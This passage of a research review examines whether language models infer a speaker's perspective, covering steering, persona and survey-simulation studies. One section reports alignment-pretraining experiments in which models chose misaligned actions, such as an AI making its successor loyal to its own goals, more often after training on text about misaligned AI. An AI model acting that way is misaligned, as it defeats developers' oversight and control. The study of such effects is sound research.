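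To find out what the axis represents before post-training, they calculated it from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. They then gave the base models openings that showed only that the speaker was describing themselves. Some, such as "My job is to" and "I exist to", were meant to elicit a purpose, and others, such as "I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am", were meant to elicit traits. The models generated 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength.

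Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the continuations into ten categories of purpose, including mental health, coaching, religion, professional services and family roles, and ten categories of traits. Steering towards the assistant had these effects:

| | Gemma 2 27B base | Llama 3.1 70B base |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | More supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant; fewer religious ones | The same |
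| Traits that became more common | Agreeable ones, such as friendly, kind and helpful | The same |
| Traits that became less common | Outgoing ones, such as energetic; negative ones, such as anxious or stubborn | Open ones, such as creative and curious |

Lu and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's assistant character derives mainly from helpful human characters that the base model already had, and that associations such as being an AI came later. The experiment also shows that the activations influence the text, because changing them changed what kind of person the base model wrote as. The change affected both occupation and character, so it was broader than the effect of the sentiment unit.

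But the openings gave the model almost no evidence about the speaker. In the mixture formula, steering changed which speakers had the most weight before any evidence arrived. The experiment did not test whether a base model that reads the farmer's letter forms an internal estimate of the farmer and relies on it. Steering might also have made words such as "help" and "support" more likely, and those words might have led the model to write as a therapist. Steering along random directions of the same length would at least show how specific the effect is to this axis.

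The effect of steering also depends on the direction used. Lu and colleagues tried a second direction, the main dimension along which the roles' activations differ. In Gemma, steering along it also made religious purposes less common, but it increased professional occupations more sharply than the first had and reduced mental health occupations. In Llama 3.1 70B, this dimension did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the others, and the steering results were ambiguous.

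The base Gemma model was also run on the role-playing text that the instruction-tuned version had written. The main dimensions of its activations were nearly identical to those of the instruction-tuned model, so base models may already organise characters much as chatbots do. However, both models processed the same text, so some of the agreement could reflect differences in wording between a bard's answers and an engineer's.

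### One trait or a whole perspective

Liking a product, being truthful and leaning left are single traits, but the farmer's perspective connects many opinions. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) looked for such connections in eight instruction-tuned models, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main case. They told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, then recorded its activations for more than 9,000 common words. They built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, from the average differences between pairs of opposite words.

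Without a persona, whether a word fell on the liberal or the conservative side was unrelated to whether it fell on the good or the bad side (correlation 0.02). With a persona, words from that persona's political side tended to fall on the good side, with a correlation of 0.75 for the liberal persona and 0.79 for the conservative one.

That much could follow from the party labels in the prompt. But other axes also moved, though the prompt contained none of their words. This is more like a change of outlook than a change of position on one question. Kozlowski and colleagues compared axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for axes that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. With the liberal persona, "collective" had a similarity of 0.35 to "strong" and 0.29 to "good", but with the conservative persona both figures were close to zero. The similarity between "hard" and "strong" was 0.55 for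 the conservative persona and 0.26 for the liberal one.

The researchers trained much simpler models, which learn only from the words that occur near each other, on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between these models correlated with the differences between the personas at 0.64 on average. The personas reproduced real differences in how liberals and conservatives write, but simple word association produced many of the same differences. The surface view would therefore predict them too, so they don't show that the language models had inferred a speaker.

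Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes to detect truth, using uncontroversial statements and no persona. When they applied these probes to controversial statements, the ratings shifted with the persona's politics, so the probes were partly tracking what the current speaker would call true. In the farmer's letter, a similar probe might classify "Lynx hunt in packs" as true. That result would be informative to someone studying perspective, but only if they knew that what the probe measures changes with the speaker.

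| Result | Type of model | Kind of evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radford and colleagues | Trained only to predict reviews | Probe and steering | Attitude to a product |
| Shai | Trained only to predict artificial sequences | Probe | Probabilities of a few hidden states |
| Joshi and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Probe and further training | Truthfulness |
| Kim and colleagues | Chat or instruction-tuned | Probe and steering | Position between liberal and conservative |
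| Lu and colleagues | Base, trained on web-scale text | Steering | Occupation and character when the prompt says almost nothing |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Instruction-tuned | Comparison of activations | Relations among 33 pairs of opposites |

Lu and colleagues' experiment gives the most direct evidence that an internal direction affects who speaks in a base model's text. Evidence that a prompt changes many connected attitudes at once comes from instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests such as "respond as a conservative". Researchers could repeat Kozlowski and colleagues' comparison on a base model by replacing that request with a page by a conservative writer on a subject unrelated to party politics. If the same axes moved, they could cancel the movement as the model wrote and see whether the writer's outlook disappeared from the continuation.

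## Whether single-viewpoint documents in the training data are the cause

Andreas's argument for speaker inference assumes that most documents have one author with a settled outlook. Web text only partly meets that condition. A model could also learn about speakers in other ways, such as from labels or from what other people write about them.

### How much of the web speaks in one voice

Corpus reports usually sort documents by source, topic and quality. They rarely count the speakers in each document, so it is hard to say how much web text consists of one person writing at length. A blog post or an opinion column is mostly one person's voice. A forum thread may have thirty voices, and a news report quotes people who disagree with each other within a neutral narration. Cookie notices and product listings have no speaker in any useful sense.

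The Olmo 3 corpus also contains pages that offer a model little practice at following a person's outlook. In an audit by Minder and colleagues, a stronger model re-examined 975 documents from the corpus that a classifier had put in its most harmful class, and judged 61 percent of them harmless. The classifier's typical mistakes were domain-registration records, spam aimed at search engines, safety data sheets and source code. The sample is far from random, so it can't be used to estimate how common such pages are in the corpus as a whole.

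Machine-written text is a growing part of the training data, since developers now generate synthetic documents at pretraining scale. Each page may be perfectly consistent, but a million pages written by one model would give the model being trained less practice at telling writers apart than a million pages by different people.

The number of voices in a document probably matters less than whether a change of voice announces itself. A user name or a quotation mark tells the model that someone else is about to speak. An unmarked change does more damage, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose again that writers hostile and friendly to lynx are equally common, and that each hostile sentence is twice as likely to come from a hostile writer. Before every sentence, a writer from the other camp takes over with probability $s$, and nothing in the text marks the change. If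 $p$ is an ideal reader's probability that the writer of the next sentence is hostile, reading a hostile sentence changes it to

$$p' = \frac{2p(1-s) + (1-p)s}{1+p}.$$

| Chance of an unmarked change before each sentence | Probability that the next writer is hostile, after four hostile sentences | The most it can reach, however many hostile sentences follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 100% |
| 1% | 93% | 98% |
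| 10% | 80% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, earlier sentences contain no information about the next writer, so training would not lead a model to track the writer. In the 10 percent row, tracking the writer still helps prediction. Andreas's argument can therefore hold even if many documents contain several voices, and a thread in which every comment opens with a user name is hardly evidence against it.

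### What packing teaches

Training also introduces changes of speaker that were not in the original web documents. Minder and colleagues used 500 billion tokens from about 500 million documents, or roughly 1,000 tokens per document, while their models read 2,048 tokens at a time. To fill that window, the researchers joined unrelated documents end to end with a marker between them. A full window holds about two documents' worth of text on average, so it might contain the end of a recipe followed by a letter about lynx.

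Unlike Li and colleagues, Minder and colleagues let the model use one packed document to predict the next, and they numbered positions continuously across the window. When a letter follows a recipe, for example, the model can use the recipe to predict the letter, but the recipe doesn't help. The prediction penalty therefore trains the model to start afresh after the marker between documents, much as it would after a new user name in a thread.

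Packing would do little harm even without a marker between documents. If a sentence has 20 tokens, a 1,000-token document has 50 sentences, so the writer would change about once every 50 sentences, or 2 percent of the time. If half of the new writers happened to agree with the previous one, the viewpoint would change only 1 percent of the time, which corresponds to the 1 percent row of the table.

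A researcher could test whether existing base models ignore text before the marker between documents by prompting them with the farmer's letter, the marker, and then the title "Some thoughts on the release of lynx". A model that ignores the letter should produce the same mix of friendly and hostile continuations as it does from the title alone. Any extra hostility would come from the letter's wording, which would still be influencing the model despite the marker. If a blank line replaces the marker, the farmer is more likely to still be the writer, so the difference between the two conditions would show how much of the effect depends on having the same speaker.

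### Agents who agree with one another

To infer the farmer's views on the village school from the farmer's views on lynx, a model has to know which opinions writers tend to hold together. Joshi and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch on arithmetic.

Each training example was one equation preceded by a token for its author, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5". Every operator had two meanings, and the researchers chose one at random to count as true. If the true meaning of "op" is addition, then 5 is the true answer and 1, the result of subtraction, is false. Truthful authors used an operator's true meaning between 80 and 100 percent of the time, and untruthful authors between 0 and 20 percent.

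One experiment had four authors and between 8 and 20 operators. In one corpus, authors A and B were truthful on every operator, and C and D were untruthful on every operator. In the other corpus, each author was truthful on a separate set of operators, so no two authors had much in common. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the activations at the equals sign to predict whether the network was about to give a true answer, using half of the operators for fitting and the other half for testing. Whatever the number of operators, the probe did better when the truthful authors formed a group, and its scores varied less from run to run.

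The second experiment asked whether a network would extend an author's habits to a new subject. It had seven authors and four operators. The network saw A, B and C use all four operators, but it saw D, E, F and G use only three. D had been untruthful on all three, G had been truthful on all three, and E and F were mixed. The researchers ran this ten times with different operator meanings and looked at the probability of the true answer on the fourth operator:

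| Authors seen on all four operators | What the network did with D and G on the fourth |
|---|---|
| A and B truthful, C untruthful | Mostly false answers for D and mostly true ones for G, with little variation between runs |
| A, B and C each truthful on two, with little overlap | No clear pattern; G tended to get false answers |

In the first row, a learner that had grouped G with A and B should predict that G answers truthfully about 90 percent of the time, the middle of the range for truthful authors. In the second row, the author most like G happened to be untruthful on the fourth operator, so the network wrongly predicted untruthful answers from G as well.

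Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the network computes only the answer that fits the author, and it seems to compute both the true and the false one. For the untruthful D, probes recovered the true answer from the activations 93 percent of the time and the false one 96 percent. For the truthful G, the figures were 100 and 79 percent. Control probes for an unrelated operation reached 45 to 48 percent when it replaced the true answer and 24 to 25 percent when it replaced the false one. If large models do the same, a model that writes "Lynx hunt in packs" for the farmer may also have computed the correct statement.

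The researchers chose the true meanings at random, so nothing in the equations makes them truer than the others. The networks learned who agrees with whom, which is the knowledge the farmer's case requires.

But this experiment provides very little evidence about single-viewpoint documents, because its training data contains no documents. Each example is one equation, linked to the same author's other equations by a token that identifies the author, and most web pages have no such token. Joshi and colleagues accept that a real model has to infer the author from the text. They also made true and false answers equally easy to compute and had truthful authors agree on nearly everything, but neither is necessarily true of real writers.

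### Changing what a corpus contains about one speaker

Experiments on larger models alter the real web text in the training data. The experiment with Chinese state media tested only instruction-tuned models, but *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for base models. It tests whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly when it writes as an AI assistant.

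They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in a later stage. One model got the ordinary text. For another, they removed documents that matched a list of AI-related terms, about 9 percent of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations doing what the people responsible for them would want (aligned behaviour), and the other's showed them not doing so (misaligned behaviour). The synthetic documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

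The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The prompt said "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", and the researchers averaged the results over eight layouts, including both orders of the answers. They had written the synthetic documents around the 2,671 questions that came from articles and held back the 1,503 that came from textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

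| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Misaligned AI added only in a final 1 billion tokens | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Aligned AI added only in a final 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions is the most convincing result for documents added throughout, because no synthetic document was about those questions. The effect of removing text about AI is less certain. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest preference for a particular answer position. As in the survey tests, such a preference can pull a model's average towards an even split, so it may explain some of this model's 45 percent. Tice and colleagues trained each model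 only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much scores vary between training runs.

The models in the final two rows changed more than the models that got synthetic text throughout training, although they saw only about 500 million synthetic tokens rather than 5.5 billion. The share of a corpus that presents a viewpoint is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a base model unless one also knows when in training the text appeared. The order of the results changed again after post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained throughout on text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

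Papers, news articles and textbook chapters that describe an AI from outside changed what the model did when it answered as the AI, even though most were presumably written in the voice of a researcher or a journalist. This makes it harder to argue that models learn a perspective only from documents written from that perspective. A model may likewise learn how hill farmers think partly from reporters and novelists. However, a newspaper article that describes a farmer consistently still has a stable character for the model to track.

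The change was also fairly narrow. On a standard personality questionnaire, the models differed little in traits such as openness and extraversion. The researchers also rewrote old novels to include a good AI, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a steadfast AI companion, but this had much less effect than the documents about high-stakes situations. In another variant, the well-behaved character in 28,872 stories was an entity named only by a special token. A model prompted to be that entity chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. This might mean that the method works for speakers other than AI assistants, but the researchers had also removed text about AI from the model's training data, which could account for some of the improvement.

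### Writing a new speaker into the corpus

Minder and colleagues went further and added a speaker they had designed to the corpus. They wrote a constitution of 35 principles on matters such as dignity, honesty and the use of power. They then gave another language model parts of 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus, and had it write a first-person reflection on each in light of those principles. Half of the text it commented on was potentially harmful. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55 percent of the training text.

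A reflection appears at a random point in its document, after a special token that marks the change of speaker. The model can use the document so far to predict the reflection, but it cannot use the reflection to predict the rest of the document. The position numbers also resume where they stopped before the reflection, so adding a second speaker does not break the continuity of the original text.

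The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. At each size, they compared five versions: ordinary text, ordinary text without training on the harmful documents, reflections from the start, reflections only in the last stage, and both. All five then received the same post-training, in which the assistant's answers also drew on the constitution. In one test, the model had to pick which of four actions fits the constitution, so guessing would score 25 percent. Another test measured how often the model chose a risky action, such as deceiving people, in a moral dilemma.

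| Model | Constitution questions, ordinary text | Constitution questions, reflections from the start | Fall in risky choices due to reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, base | 49.3% | 52.1% | 2.8 points |
| 3 billion parameters, post-trained | 55.2% | 66.7% | 18.2 points |
| 1.7 billion parameters, post-trained | 26% | 37% | 2.2 points |

The base and post-trained models got different prompts, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. For the base model, the difference on the constitution questions could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.23$). On the dilemmas, the base model with reflections made slightly fewer risky choices at every checkpoint during training, by 3.9 points on average. Nearly all of the benefit therefore appeared after post-training.

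An earlier report by Minder, Jiao and colleagues, which covers only the smaller model, has the same limitation. Its main result, also measured after post-training, was that reflections from the start reduced successful attempts to get harmful answers by 63 percent.

The small effect on the base model could mean that pretraining hardly taught it the new speaker's values, or that it learned them but the test prompts did not elicit answers from that speaker's perspective. The researchers presented the questions as plain text, probably without the special token that precedes every reflection. If a base model infers the speaker from the prompt, these prompts contained little to indicate the new speaker. Repeating the test with the token in the prompt would distinguish the two explanations.

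There is some evidence that the model had learned the values, and that what the reflections taught it about one speaker carried over to the assistant. Both the reflections and the answers in the post-training data cite the constitution's articles by number. When the researchers removed every answer that cited a particular article, the model trained on reflections still cited it after post-training, at an average of 21 percent of the usual rate. The model trained on ordinary text instead never did, because it had never seen the article.

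The voice of the reflections also mattered. In the smaller model, third-person reflections left the score on the constitution questions close to that of ordinary text. This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that descriptions from outside are enough. However, Minder and colleagues measured the score after post-training on first-person answers, which resemble first-person reflections more than third-person ones, so the result may reflect post-training more than how a base model learns a speaker.

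### Labels for the source

The special token before each reflection labels the speaker, as do the author tokens in the arithmetic experiment. Web-scale training can use labels too. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained the model CTRL on texts that each began with a code naming its source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum, so that users could request that kind of text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each page's web address before its text for most of training, then left the addresses out at the end so that the model would also work without them. Other researchers have labeled documents by the values they express.

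These methods show that a model can use a stated source, but they do not show that it infers an unstated one. If anything, a label makes learning to infer the source less useful, because the text already states it.

Labels could still help measure how well a model infers the writer from the text. Telling an ideal reader which of $N$ equally common writers produced a document lowers its total prediction penalty by at most $\ln N$, however long the document is. This limit is 1.1 for the three types of author in the toy encyclopedia and 13.8 for a million writers. Even with a million writers, that is less than 0.014 per token over a document of 1,000 tokens. The reduction should also come early, before the text has made clear who the writer is. If a label still helps a model substantially on the last page of a long letter, the model has not inferred as much from the letter as it could have.

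### Text from another period

Training a model only on text from an earlier period replaces the whole population of writers in its corpus. One such model, talkie, usually answers "Who are you?" as a person of that period, whereas a chatbot would say that it is an AI. This fits the idea that a model's default speaker depends on who wrote its corpus, though answers to direct questions may also reflect training done after pretraining.

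A model of this kind provides little evidence about whether continuity within documents is the cause. Old books and letters have continuous viewpoints too, and some are much longer than a web page. Their spelling, subjects and common knowledge also differ from those of the modern web, so comparing the model with a modern one could not isolate the effect of viewpoint.

### The experiment that is missing

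None of these experiments trains a web-scale model on the same text altered so that documents no longer keep a single viewpoint. Xie and colleagues came closest. Their networks failed to learn from examples in a prompt when the training text had no consistent hidden concept, but their documents were artificial and had no speakers.

Shuffling the sentences of a web corpus would not be enough. It would also destroy topics, plots, names and repeated phrases, so a model trained on it would get worse at almost everything, and nobody could say which loss was responsible. A better comparison would use two corpora with equally many breaks:

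1. Take documents on the same subject, such as two letters about lynx, and cut each in half.
2. For the first corpus, join the first half of one to the second half of another whose writer agrees.
3. For the second corpus, join the halves without regard to whether the writers agree.
4. Train the same model on each, and give both the farmer's letter to continue.

Both corpora would have the same sudden changes of style and personal detail, but only the first would keep the same viewpoint throughout. If continuity of viewpoint is the cause, the model trained on the second corpus should drift from the farmer's opinions sooner. If both models keep to those opinions equally well, associations between words, or other people's descriptions of farmers, may be enough to explain the behavior.

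Sorting the documents by viewpoint would be the difficult part. Most web documents are not political, and classifiers of political slant misclassify some documents. Researchers would also need to consider other kinds of viewpoint, perhaps starting with product reviews, which come with a rating.

The computing cost is modest by comparison. Minder and colleagues needed about 6,300 GPU-hours to pretrain a model with 3 billion parameters. At the price that Tice and colleagues assume, $1.75 per GPU-hour, two such models would cost about $22,000. The smaller model took only 790 GPU-hours, but using that size would be risky. Even after post-training, the reflections hardly changed the smaller model's choices in the moral dilemmas, but they changed the larger model's a good deal. If two small models continued the farmer's letter equally well, they could just be too small to show a difference.

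## How closely the continuation matches real speakers, and for how long

Nobody can check what the farmer above Carrow would have written next, because he doesn't exist. Recorded conversations are different. A researcher can cut one off just before someone speaks, let a model write the reply, and compare it with what the person said. Kang and colleagues did this with base models and their instruction-tuned versions, using five collections of English conversations:

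| Collection | Conversations | Replies to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Comments between two people | 1,024 |
| WildChat | People talking to a chatbot | 1,024 |
| LMSYS-Chat | People talking to a chatbot | 1,024 |
| MultiWOZ | One person helping another with bookings and sights in Cambridge | 807 |
| DialOp | Two people planning a trip, one with a private list of wishes | 306 |

The paper lists seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, but its tables cover only six because they omit Mistral-7B. The base models received the conversation as plain text, ending with the next speaker's label. The instruction-tuned models received the same text and an instruction to continue as that person. Each model wrote eight versions of every reply.

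### Four measures of likeness

Perplexity restates the average prediction penalty as a number of equally likely choices. A penalty of 0.69 per token, for example, is a perplexity of 2. Kang and colleagues computed each model's perplexity on the human reply and on a reply the model had written itself. If a model's probabilities match the way people write, the two figures should be similar. These are some of the results for Reddit:

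| Model | Human reply | Its own reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, instruction-tuned | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 32.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 |

The post-trained Qwen models had very low perplexity on their own replies and high perplexity on human ones. On WildChat, the base models' perplexity on their own replies was 1.4 to 2.5 times their perplexity on human ones, so Kang and colleagues overstate the match when they describe these models as close to parity. The base models' replies may wander more than people's do. The models may also have been trained on some of the conversations, which are public, and that would make the human replies easier to predict.

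The second measure, MAUVE, compares a collection of model replies with a collection of human ones. Software converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content, then sorts all the replies into groups of similar ones, about a hundred groups for a thousand replies. A score of 1 means the two collections are statistically indistinguishable. The score falls if the model writes kinds of reply that people rarely write, or fails to write kinds that people commonly write.

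| Collection | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 |
| WildChat | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 |
| DialOp | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

The paper emphasises the scores of 0.95 to 0.97 in the first three rows. Every base model reached them except Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores are the low ends of the ranges on the two chatbot collections. The match was much poorer in the last two rows, where the person had a specific task, but these collections are smaller and their scores may not be directly comparable with the others.

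For the third measure, Kang and colleagues labelled each turn in MultiWOZ by its function, such as informing, requesting or thanking. They compared how often people and models produced each sequence of these dialogue acts using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical and grows as they diverge. For sequences of three turns, base models scored 0.33 to 0.35 and instruction-tuned models 0.31 to 0.41. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 pairs, the base model was closer to people than the instruction-tuned one.

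In the Qwen2.5 pairs, by contrast, the instruction-tuned versions were slightly closer to people than the base versions on sequences of three acts, and clearly closer on single acts (0.11 and 0.12, against 0.17 and 0.18). The post-trained Qwen3-8B was also closer than its base version on single acts. The model produced only the last act in each sequence, and the others came from the real conversation. This measure therefore supports base models less strongly than the first two do.

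The fourth measure counts how many of their private wishes the travellers in DialOp mention. The count was 0.9 per utterance for people, 0.9 to 1.2 for base models, and 2.8 to 6.6 for instruction-tuned models. In one conversation, the other person opened by asking how the traveller was. The human traveller replied that they were fine, and the base model generated a similar reply. The instruction-tuned model's reply went straight on to a request for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. A speaker's aims are part of their perspective, but people seldom announce them all at once. Part of the gap comes from the annotation, which was done by another language model. It recognised wishes more easily when instruction-tuned models repeated them word for word than when base models paraphrased them.

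### Matching a crowd and matching a person

A model can match the spread of opinion in a population without adopting the perspective of the speaker in its prompt. Suppose half the people on a forum support the release of lynx and half oppose it. A model that ignores who is speaking, and supports or opposes the release at random with equal probability, will match the forum's overall split but give each person the wrong opinion half the time.

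MAUVE cannot detect this failure because Kang and colleagues computed it from the replies alone. Shuffling a model's replies among the conversations would not change the score.

The variety of a model's replies does not show how closely they match real speakers either. Among eight replies to the same Reddit conversation, base models produced the equivalent of 6.2 to 6.5 distinct ones and instruction-tuned models 3.3 to 5.1. Each conversation has only one human reply, so there is no human figure to compare these with. A model that identified the speaker exactly should also produce less varied replies than one that could not.

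Perplexity is the only measure that depends on the particular speaker, since it scores that person's actual reply given their earlier words. In the lynx example, a model that ignores the speaker has a perplexity of 2 on the choice between hostile and friendly, while one that assigns 90 percent probability to the correct side has a perplexity of 1.1. In all five collections, all six base models had lower perplexity on human replies than their instruction-tuned versions, which is the paper's best evidence that the base models follow individual speakers more closely.

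However, grammar, topic and the previous message also make a reply predictable, whoever is speaking. To isolate the speaker's effect, a researcher could replace the speaker's earlier comments with someone else's on the same topic and measure how much perplexity rises. Kang and colleagues did not include this control.

One of the few printed sample replies comes from a Reddit thread about a video game, where a player who has admitted to being bad at the game is defending a favourite character. The player's real reply, in unpunctuated lower case, is about switching to other characters when frustrated. The base version of Mistral-Small wrote "Ty, maybe im just disappointed that im not better". This fits the player's style and earlier admission, but sounds more dejected than the real reply.

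Wider research on simulated people faces the same difficulty. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarises that research as showing that models reproduce the overall distribution of answers more reliably than individual answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) says that attempts to make simulated and human behaviour interchangeable, such as by adjusting the prompt, lack formal statistical guarantees.

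### Simulated survey respondents

Much of that research began with *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. The researchers gave the base model GPT-3 short first-person profiles of real survey respondents, with statements such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and had it answer as each of them. They called the result a silicon sample. Their claim is about groups, and they say it does not imply that GPT-3 can simulate a specific individual.

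In their first study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as real respondents had done. Human judges thought that 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's came from a person. They guessed the writer's politics correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 percent by chance. GPT-3's lists conveyed a political viewpoint, though slightly less clearly than the human ones. Kang and colleagues object to this kind of test because a judge who sees one list at a time cannot tell whether a model's lists are too similar to each other.

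The second study compared votes person by person. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 up to ten facts about each respondent, including party, ideology, race and churchgoing, followed by the start of a sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for". They counted the candidate to which GPT-3 gave the higher probability as its prediction. The table shows how often the prediction matched the respondent's reported vote.

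| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong supporters of a party | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak supporters of a party | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have copied reports of the 2020 vote. But when a profile describes a strong Republican, the vote is easy to guess. When the profile did not mention a party preference, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, so the profiles may not have contained enough information.

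In the third study, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. They used Cramér's V, a measure of association, to check whether the answers were associated with each other as they are in people. The average difference between GPT-3's values and the human ones was −0.026, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), a later reanalysis, found that the result depended heavily on how the researcher set up the simulation. Across set-ups, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, and the average size of the error ranged from 0.08 to 0.19.

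### Why a life story narrows the choice

A profile gives little information about a person, as a rough calculation indicates. Suppose a country has 260 million adults, and a profile specifies sex, one of six age groups, one of five levels of education, one of five income bands, one of four ethnic groups and one of three political affiliations. There are 3,600 possible profiles, so each fits about 72,000 people on average. Identifying one of them would take about sixteen more facts, each true of half the remaining people. The speaker mixture gives some weight to all 72,000, who disagree with each other about most things.

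A life story supplies many such facts, many of them indirectly. The farmer's letter does not give his income or education, but the brother's dog, the thirty-one years on the hill and the way he talks about the ministry rule out a great many people. Some facts are less useful than others, since a childhood nickname may identify someone without revealing anything about their views on lynx.

A prompt that gives only a label, such as "I am a Republican", may also lead a model to write what outsiders think a Republican would say, because many people who write about Republicans are not Republicans. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) call this shallow binding in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*. In deep binding, the model answers as a member of the group would.

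Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, tested life stories with base models. They prompted a model with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 invented autobiographies. They then asked each invented narrator demographic questions several times, to estimate the probability of each trait, and matched the narrators to real survey respondents. The quality of a match between respondent $h_i$ and narrator $v_j$ is

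$$w(h_i, v_j) = \prod_{l=1}^{k} P(d_{jl} = t_{il}),$$

where $t_{il}$ is the respondent's $l$-th trait and $P(d_{jl} = t_{il})$ is the probability that the narrator has it. For example, a narrator who answers "Republican" 80 percent of the time and "over 65" half the time has a weight of 0.4 for a Republican over 65. After matching, the researchers added the respondent's traits to the story and gave the model questions from three Pew surveys. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, so lower is better.

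| Prompt | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B, life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, short biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, life story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| One random half of the respondents against the other | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, life stories closed 4 to 14 percent of the gap between the short biography's score and the best score one could expect. With Mixtral, they made the match worse on two of the three surveys. The questions had lettered options, so some of the remaining gap may come from the models' preference for particular letters, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

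The improvements of 18 and 27 percent that the paper advertises come from comparing well-matched stories with randomly assigned ones, not with short biographies. With random stories, Llama's distance on the first survey was 0.270, worse than with no story. A story about the wrong person pulled the answers away from those of the respondents, so the model was using more than the list of traits.

Kang and colleagues' 2025 study lengthened Moon and colleagues' stories by turning them into interviews. A base model answered up to ten open-ended questions from an oral-history project, with all its earlier answers in the prompt, and produced about 2,500 tokens on average. Kang and colleagues then tested the simulated interviewees on what partisans think of each other, a topic on which a group's members and outsiders often differ. Among real people, supporters of the two parties differed by an average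 of 1.63 points in their ratings of Democrats. Mistral-Small produced a gap of 0.05 when prompted with a list of traits, 1.00 with Moon and colleagues' stories and 1.02 with interviews. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gaps were 0.23, 0.38 and 0.76.

On questions about whether each party would subvert democracy, Qwen2-72B matched Democrats' answers only slightly better with an interview (a distance of 0.086) than with a list of traits (0.089). But in a controlled test with Mistral-Small, the match improved steadily as the average story grew from 598 to 2,107 words, as one would expect if longer stories narrow the choice of speaker. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) has since used the same interview method to simulate groups of people.

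All these comparisons are between distributions. An invented narrator has no real counterpart to check the model's answers against, so even a perfect match would not show whether a model can predict one person's opinions from their life story. Testing this requires interviews with real people. Moon and colleagues consider that approach promising, but note that the interviews are expensive and hard to share because of privacy.

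### What post-training changes

In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) tested how well six open-source models simulate the attitudes of human populations with and without alignment. Alignment is the part of post-training that adjusts a model's behaviour to human preferences. Several of the researchers also worked on the GPT-3 study. Kang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that base models retain greater behavioural fidelity.

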